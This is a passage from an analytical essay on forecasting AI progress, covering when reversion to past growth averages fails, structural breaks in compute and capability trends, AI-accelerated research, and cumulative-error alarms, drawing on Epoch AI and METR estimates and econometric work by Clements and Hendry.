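The full model did best in every period. After 1988, both simpler models did worse than the historical average, but combining their components did better. One likely reason is that the components' errors partly cancelled out.

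The 24% improvement since 1988 is less solid than it looks, because it is based on squared errors, which give large errors more weight. The average absolute error fell only from 4.03 to 3.95 percentage points a year, so the model must have avoided some very bad forecasts without being much closer in a typical year.

Ma and colleagues also tested other ways to measure valuation. When they replaced the P/E ratio with the value of the stock market relative to GDP, the model's squared error since 1988 went from 24% lower than the historical average's to 21% higher. The model in the table was the best overall of fifteen, so part of its lead is probably luck. A single well-chosen predictor, the dividend yield adjusted for share buybacks and new share issues, reduced the squared error by 54% after 1988, more than twice as much as the full model.

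This is an imperfect test of each input because the researchers defined the change in valuation as whatever part of the return the dividend yield and past dividend growth did not explain. If dividends grew faster than their past average, the extra return counted as a change in valuation. The regression can therefore correct for errors in dividend growth, which improves the forecast of the total return but makes it harder to tell which input the model forecast correctly.

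The fund manager GMO's forecasts are a cleaner example of scoring by input. GMO assumed that valuations would return to their average over seven years. A 2017 Economist article, reprinted by BusinessMirror, found that the assets GMO expected to do best had relatively high returns and those it expected to do worst had low ones. Its forecasts for emerging-market bonds and international shares were within 1.5 percentage points a year of actual returns, but it underestimated returns on American shares by about four points a year.

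GMO forecast dividend growth fairly accurately, and all of its error came from valuation. An error of four percentage points a year compounds to about 32% over seven years, or 0.12 OOMs. Expecting valuations to fall 24% when they stayed the same would produce an error of that size. American valuations remained above their historical average throughout, and the article suggests low interest rates and unusually high profits as possible reasons.

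GMO and the regression model from Ma and colleagues used much the same components but treated reversion differently. GMO fixed both the level to revert to and the time to reach it, while Ma and colleagues estimated the response from past data and updated it every year. The regression can therefore adjust when valuations stay high, but it adjusts slowly because it uses more than a century of data.

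### How much the record can support

There are very few independent cases. Davidson built on Cotra's work, and both expected slow algorithmic progress, so their errors amount to little more than one failure. Dean published his forecast less than nine months before anyone could first check it. All three forecasts and Epoch AI's 2022 projection underestimated AI's growth during the same boom, and most of the measurements showing this come from Epoch AI.

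Share returns have a longer record, but the years from 1891 to 2020 contain only thirteen separate decades, and just over three have passed since 1988. The article about GMO covers a single firm, in a period when American shares did unusually well.

In these cases, forecasters did best on inputs with a long record of steady growth, such as the price of computing and dividends. They made their largest errors when they expected a lower rate or level than recent data suggested. Cotra used a lower rate of algorithmic progress than the one in her main source, Dean expected chip production to grow more slowly than it had in 2024, and GMO expected valuations to fall.

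Extrapolating the latest trend does not always work. The tenfold yearly growth in compute that OpenAI reported in 2018, for example, did not last. People also review famous forecasts that missed a boom more often than obscure ones that wrongly expected a boom to continue, which makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is.

The AI forecasts have not yet tested mean reversion much, because the main slowdowns they predict are still to come. In Davidson's original settings, growth in physical compute falls to about 25% a year around 2029, when training reaches its maximum share of the world's chips. Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year after 2027, so his should be the first of these forecasts to provide a real test.

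## When reversion to past averages fails, and how to notice

Mean reversion can fail when the conditions behind an input's past growth don't return. One cause is a structural break, a lasting change in the process behind a series, after which the old average no longer describes it. A forecaster who misses the break will keep predicting a slowdown or recovery that never comes. Reversion can also fail without a break. The record may be too short to show that growth has an average to return to, AI may speed up its own development, or growth may fall well below the average instead of settling at it.

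### When the average has moved

Growth in training compute rose from about 0.18 OOMs a year before 2010 to about 0.64 afterwards. A forecaster who noticed the first fast years and assumed an immediate return to 0.18 would have predicted 2.7 OOMs of growth over the next fifteen years. Actual growth was about 9.7 OOMs, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of nearly ten million. The faster growth lasted because neural networks kept improving with larger training runs, which gave developers a continuing reason to pay for them.

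Recalculating the average every year corrects this kind of error very slowly. Sixty years at 0.18 followed by fifteen at 0.64 give an average of 0.27, less than half the current rate.

The trend in AI capability broke more recently. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI finds that the record rose 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, and has risen 14 a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. A forecast of 6 points a year starting from o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, would have put the record at 147 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month.

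The best non-reasoning models gained 5.8 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, almost exactly their usual rate. But reasoning models overtook them, so the old average no longer described the models that set records.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for this break on four measures of capability. Epoch fitted eight curves to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the analysis can't give a precise growth rate.

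WeirdML, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. That could mean the acceleration is limited to the mathematics and coding tasks that developers train for most. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The comparison of curves also wasn't designed to find reversion. Seven of the eight curves allow only steady growth, accelerating growth, or a separate steady rate for each kind of model. Only the eighth, a line with bends, could have shown a recent slowdown among reasoning models.

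The dates and sizes of breaks vary with the method. When Epoch AI looked for a bend in the ECI without separating reasoning models from others, it found that growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That was five months before the first reasoning models came out. Measuring across the jump overstates the later growth rate. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1 in December, the record score rose at 26 points a year, nearly double the pace that followed. A forecaster who took 26 as the current rate would have been right to expect reversion, but not all the way back to 6 points a year.

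A total can also seem to break from its trend when none of its parts has. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic 10×, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company grows 3.5× a year and another, which starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, grows 10×. Their total revenue grows 4.2× in the first year, 5.1× in the second and 6.6× in the third, although neither company has sped up. Looking at each part separately shows whether any of them has broken from its own trend.

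### When the record is too short to show an average

A standard test for reversion asks how much of this year's gap from the average is left next year:

next year's gap = φ × this year's gap + random error

With a half-life of four years, φ is 0.84. If φ is 1, the growth rate drifts and has no average to return to, so the test has to distinguish 0.84 from 1.

With fifteen yearly observations, the typical error in an estimate of φ is about 0.14, almost as large as the difference between no reversion (φ = 1) and a four-year half-life (φ ≈ 0.84). The usual test, which allows one false alarm in twenty, would detect a real four-year half-life hardly more often than that. It would need roughly eighty to a hundred years of data to have an even chance of detecting one. Failing to find reversion in the AI record is therefore almost no evidence that growth won't revert.

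The estimate is also biased towards fast reversion, because the forecaster calculates the average from the same few years. If some of the fifteen growth rates are above their own average, others must be below it, which can look like reversion. When the true φ is 0.84, estimates from fifteen years average about 0.6, which implies a half-life of 1.4 years. When growth has no long-run average to revert to, the estimates are around two-thirds, which implies a half-life of 1.7 years. A forecaster who estimates a half-life of eighteen months from such data has therefore learned almost nothing about how fast growth reverts, or whether it does.

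Measuring more often doesn't help much in estimating the half-life. Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, but that is less than two years of data, and detecting reversion with a four-year half-life takes decades of it. The half-life has to come from longer series in other fields or from what is known about the input, such as how long investors can keep increasing a budget.

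### When AI speeds up its own research

Mean reversion treats fast growth as temporary, but growth can accelerate if better AI helps researchers find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al.) derives a condition for this acceleration to continue without more people or compute.

The model has two feedback loops. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with research. Let s be the percentage change in the pace of discovery when algorithmic efficiency rises 1%, without any help from AI. Let c be the percentage rise in capability from the same 1%, and r the percentage rise in the pace of discovery from 1% more capability. Algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if

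s + c × r > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the pace of discovery divided by the level already reached. If a 1% higher level raises the pace by less than 1%, the growth rate falls.

For example, if s = 0.5, c = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the sum is 0.8, and a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the growth rate to 63% of its starting value. If AI then becomes more useful to researchers and r doubles to 1.2, the sum is 1.1, and another tenfold gain makes growth 26% faster. Growth doesn't return to a fixed average in either case. Below the threshold, the growth rate keeps falling unless developers add people or compute, so a past average partly reflects how fast they were adding them.

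Cunningham's team measured AI capability with the ECI and calculated that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports since the launch of coding agents suggest a gain of about 9% per point, which appears to be rising. At 14 points a year, 9% compounds to a 3.3-fold gain in research productivity each year, while 15% would give a sevenfold gain. The estimate is rough, and engineers may overstate how much AI helps them.

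METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is more direct evidence. METR measured the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) with Anthropic's version of the ECI. Its staff's overall judgement is less certain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra growth, as METR estimates, growth without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

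Part of the acceleration may be mean reversion. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than METR's measured rate for those years, the acceleration would be 1.6× instead of 1.9×. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work.

The estimate depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it compared its models with a trend of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, but Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. After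 a jump like that, a forecaster should project growth at the old rate from the new level. The unreleased models suggest that the growth rate has risen, but nobody outside Anthropic can test them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. According to Mowshowitz, the company reported a speed-up of at least 1.5× with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7× with Haiku 5.5. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say how much. He promised a separate analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic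 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Other measures of AI's help are harder to convert into a growth rate. Anthropic's automation index, which relies on ratings by the company's own models, put the share of research and development that Claude leads at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. AI also assists with the rest, so the real speed-up could be larger, but the index doesn't measure that speed-up.

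Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with its best internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for, among other things, its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Even a large gain in output can have a small effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering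 is one part of research labour and progress also requires compute and data.

The evidence supports a real acceleration at Anthropic, probably with substantial help from AI, but not yet a self-sustaining one. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Forecasters therefore need a specific reason to predict that algorithmic progress will return to its historical rate within a year or two. They also need one to predict that the acceleration will keep increasing, because compute or data may still hold research back.

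With self-sustaining feedback, growth rises further above the old average each year, even if spending and chips grow no faster than before. After a simple break, growth stays above the old average by about the same amount each year.

### When growth falls below the average

In a standard reverting forecast, a fast growth rate falls towards its average and never passes it. An investment boom can end with spending falling outright. This can happen even while demand is still growing, because developers buy chips to increase their stock of compute. In this invented example, chips don't wear out:

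| Year | Compute needed | Growth in compute needed | Chips bought | Growth in chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3× | 67 | 3× |
| 2 | 300 | 3× | 200 | 3× |
| 3 | 450 | 1.5× | 150 | 0.75× |
| 4 | 675 | 1.5× | 225 | 1.5× |

Demand still grows in year 3, by 1.5× instead of 3×, but purchases fall by a quarter because developers need to add only 150 units of compute after adding 200 the year before. Purchases start growing again in year 4. A forecaster who expected growth in purchases to settle at 1.5× would eventually have been right but would have missed the fall, which might bankrupt a chip buyer with large debts.

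Physical limits can also push growth below its past average. Once training runs reach their most useful length, training time stops growing, however fast it grew before. Similarly, a developer that already has most of the world's chips can't increase its share much further.

Past growth gives little warning of either event. Forecasters can get more warning from the quantities that lead to it, such as revenue growth, debt, chip orders and how close a share is to 100%. One slow year doesn't prove a boom is over, since some inputs, such as price-performance, improve in bursts.

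Developers can also pause training deliberately, and the half-life formula doesn't describe the pause or the recovery afterwards. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. If training compute normally grows 5× a year, losing two weeks of growth leaves it about 6% below trend, and losing six months leaves it at less than half the trend level. Some of this loss may be temporary, since data centres keep opening during a pause and a developer can then train a bigger model.

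A longer pause would depend mostly on political decisions, which past growth rates give us almost no help in predicting. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump did not.

A forecaster can add busts or pauses to a simulation by giving them a yearly probability, a depth and a length. A 10% chance each year gives a 41% chance of at least one within five years. The 10% is a guess, but leaving these events out is the same as setting their probability to zero.

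### When one shock hits every input

Errors in separate inputs won't cancel if one event affects them all. A financial crisis, for example, would cut developers' budgets and slow algorithmic research. If chip makers then delayed their next generation of chips, price-performance would improve more slowly too.

Correlations from ordinary years can understate the risk of several inputs going wrong together. Suppose each of three inputs has a 10% chance of a very bad year. All three will have one together once in a thousand years on average if the chances are independent, but once in ten years if a single cause is behind every bad year. A decade of data without a crisis could fit either case.

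After each year, a forecaster can compare the errors across inputs. If spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency all fall short of their forecasts in the same year, the shortfalls probably have a common cause, and the forecast should include it as an event that changes every input at once. The same applies to a boom, when several inputs can beat their forecasts together for years.

### Watching the errors

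A run of errors in one direction is a simple warning of a break. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low each year, and the errors are independent, the chance that four in a row have the same sign is 12.5%. For five it is 6%, and for six 3%. But a forecaster who tracks five independent inputs for five years has a 28% chance of seeing at least one five-year run by luck.

The forecasts also have to cover separate years. Two five-year forecasts made a year apart share four years, so one surprise can make both wrong in the same direction. One-year forecasts avoid this problem.

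Counting signs ignores the size of the errors. A cumulative-error chart adds them up. In this invented example, a forecaster expects growth of 0.30 OOMs every year, and the average moves to about 0.50 after year 4:

| Year | Actual growth | Error | Cumulative error | Alarm total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
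| 4 | 0.27 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | +0.22 | +0.19 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.44 | +0.14 | +0.33 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.55 | +0.25 | +0.58 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.47 | +0.17 | +0.75 | 0.62 |

The cumulative error stays near zero for four years and then climbs by about 0.2 a year. To calculate the alarm total, the forecaster adds each year's error, subtracts a small allowance and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The allowance here is 0.04, half the typical yearly error of 0.08. The total passes the alarm threshold of 0.32, four times the typical error, in year 7. A second total, with the signs of the errors reversed, would detect a fall.

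If errors are independent and normally distributed, watching both totals gives a false alarm about once in 170 years. Halving the threshold to 0.16 would have raised the alarm in year 5, the first year after the break, but would also give a false alarm about every 20 years. For AI inputs, the typical error is uncertain, so these rates are only a guide.

The shape of the cumulative error helps identify the cause. A one-off jump in the level produces a single step and then a flat line. A new average produces a steady slope, as in the table, and self-sustaining feedback produces a slope that gets steeper every year. A bust produces a sharp drop, followed by a rise if the input catches up.

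### Clements and Hendry on old equilibria

In *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry found that the changes most damaging to economic forecasts are shifts in the average that a model treats as its equilibrium. After such a shift, the model keeps pulling its forecasts back towards the old equilibrium, even when it starts from the latest data, so the forecasts can fail year after year.

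The equation for reversion shows why. Let the old average be m and the new one m*. The forecast for next year is m plus φ times the gap between current growth and m, but actual growth is now m* plus φ times the gap from m*. On average, the difference is

(1 − φ) × (m* − m)

Current growth doesn't appear in this expression, so starting from newer data doesn't reduce the error. With a half-life of four years and a shift from 0.30 to 0.50 OOMs a year, the average error in a one-year forecast is only 0.03 OOMs, which is easy to miss among yearly errors of 0.08. The error grows to 0.39 OOMs over five years and 1.13 over ten, which makes the ten-year forecast too low by a factor of about 13. A model with slow reversion can therefore make one-year forecasts that look accurate even when its ten-year forecast is badly wrong.

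One of Clements and Hendry's remedies is to add the average of recent errors to the forecast. In the table, errors after the break average about 0.20, so this raises the growth forecast from 0.30 to 0.50. Another is differencing, which means forecasting changes from the latest value instead of a return to an average. The simplest version forecasts that next year's growth will equal this year's. The old average then has no effect, and the forecast recovers within a year of a break.

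Both remedies reduce accuracy when average growth has not changed, because they adjust the forecast in response to random variation. Suppose yearly growth varies independently around an unchanged average that the forecaster knows. Forecasting next year's growth from this year's growth instead of the average doubles the expected squared error. Forecasting total growth over T years from the average of the last k years multiplies the expected squared error by 1 + T/k. A ten-year forecast based on the last four years therefore has 3.5 times the expected squared error, and its typical error is almost twice as large. If the forecast uses only the most recent year, its typical error is 3.3 times as large.

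### Weighting recent and long-run rates

A forecaster usually can't be sure whether the average has moved. A workable rule is to estimate the probability p that the recent rate is the new average and combine the two possible futures. If the average has moved, growth stays at the recent rate. If it hasn't, growth reverts with half-life h. In year t, the weight on the recent rate is

w(t) = p + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/h)

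and the long-run average gets the rest. If p is zero, this is the ordinary half-life formula, and if p is 1, it extends the recent trend. With a four-year half-life, the weights on the recent rate are:

| Probability that the average has moved | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 48% | 26% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 59% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% | 92% |

The recent rate mostly determines next year's forecast in every row, so evidence of a break matters most for distant years. If ECI growth reverts from 14 points a year to 6 with a four-year half-life, the index gains 57 points in five years, compared with 70 if growth stays at 14. The difference is about one year of progress at the current pace, and it grows to three years of progress over a ten-year forecast.

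We can't estimate p from the alarm total alone, because the total shows that growth has left its old average but not whether it will stay away. In the invented example, a lasting shift gives growth of 0.50 OOMs a year. A temporary fast spell that starts at the same rate and fades with a four-year half-life gives 0.40 after four years, and that 0.10 gap is about the size of one ordinary yearly error.

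The forecaster therefore has to rely on what caused the change. If it came from a method that researchers will keep using, such as reasoning training, p should be fairly high, though some of the gain may still be a one-off. If it came from growth in spending, p should be low because budgets can't outgrow the economy for long. p should also be low if the growth came from shifting compute to one use, such as reinforcement learning.

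A wrong value of p, the probability that a break has occurred, can make the forecast much too high or much too low. Training compute now grows 5× a year. Over ten years it will grow by 7.0 orders of magnitude if that rate is the new average, and by 4.3 if growth reverts to the pre-2010 rate with a four-year half-life. With p at 20%, the combined forecast is about 3.5 times too high if no break has occurred and 150 times too low if one has. Raising p to 50% reduces the underestimate to a factor of 23, but the forecast is then also 23 times too high if no break has occurred.
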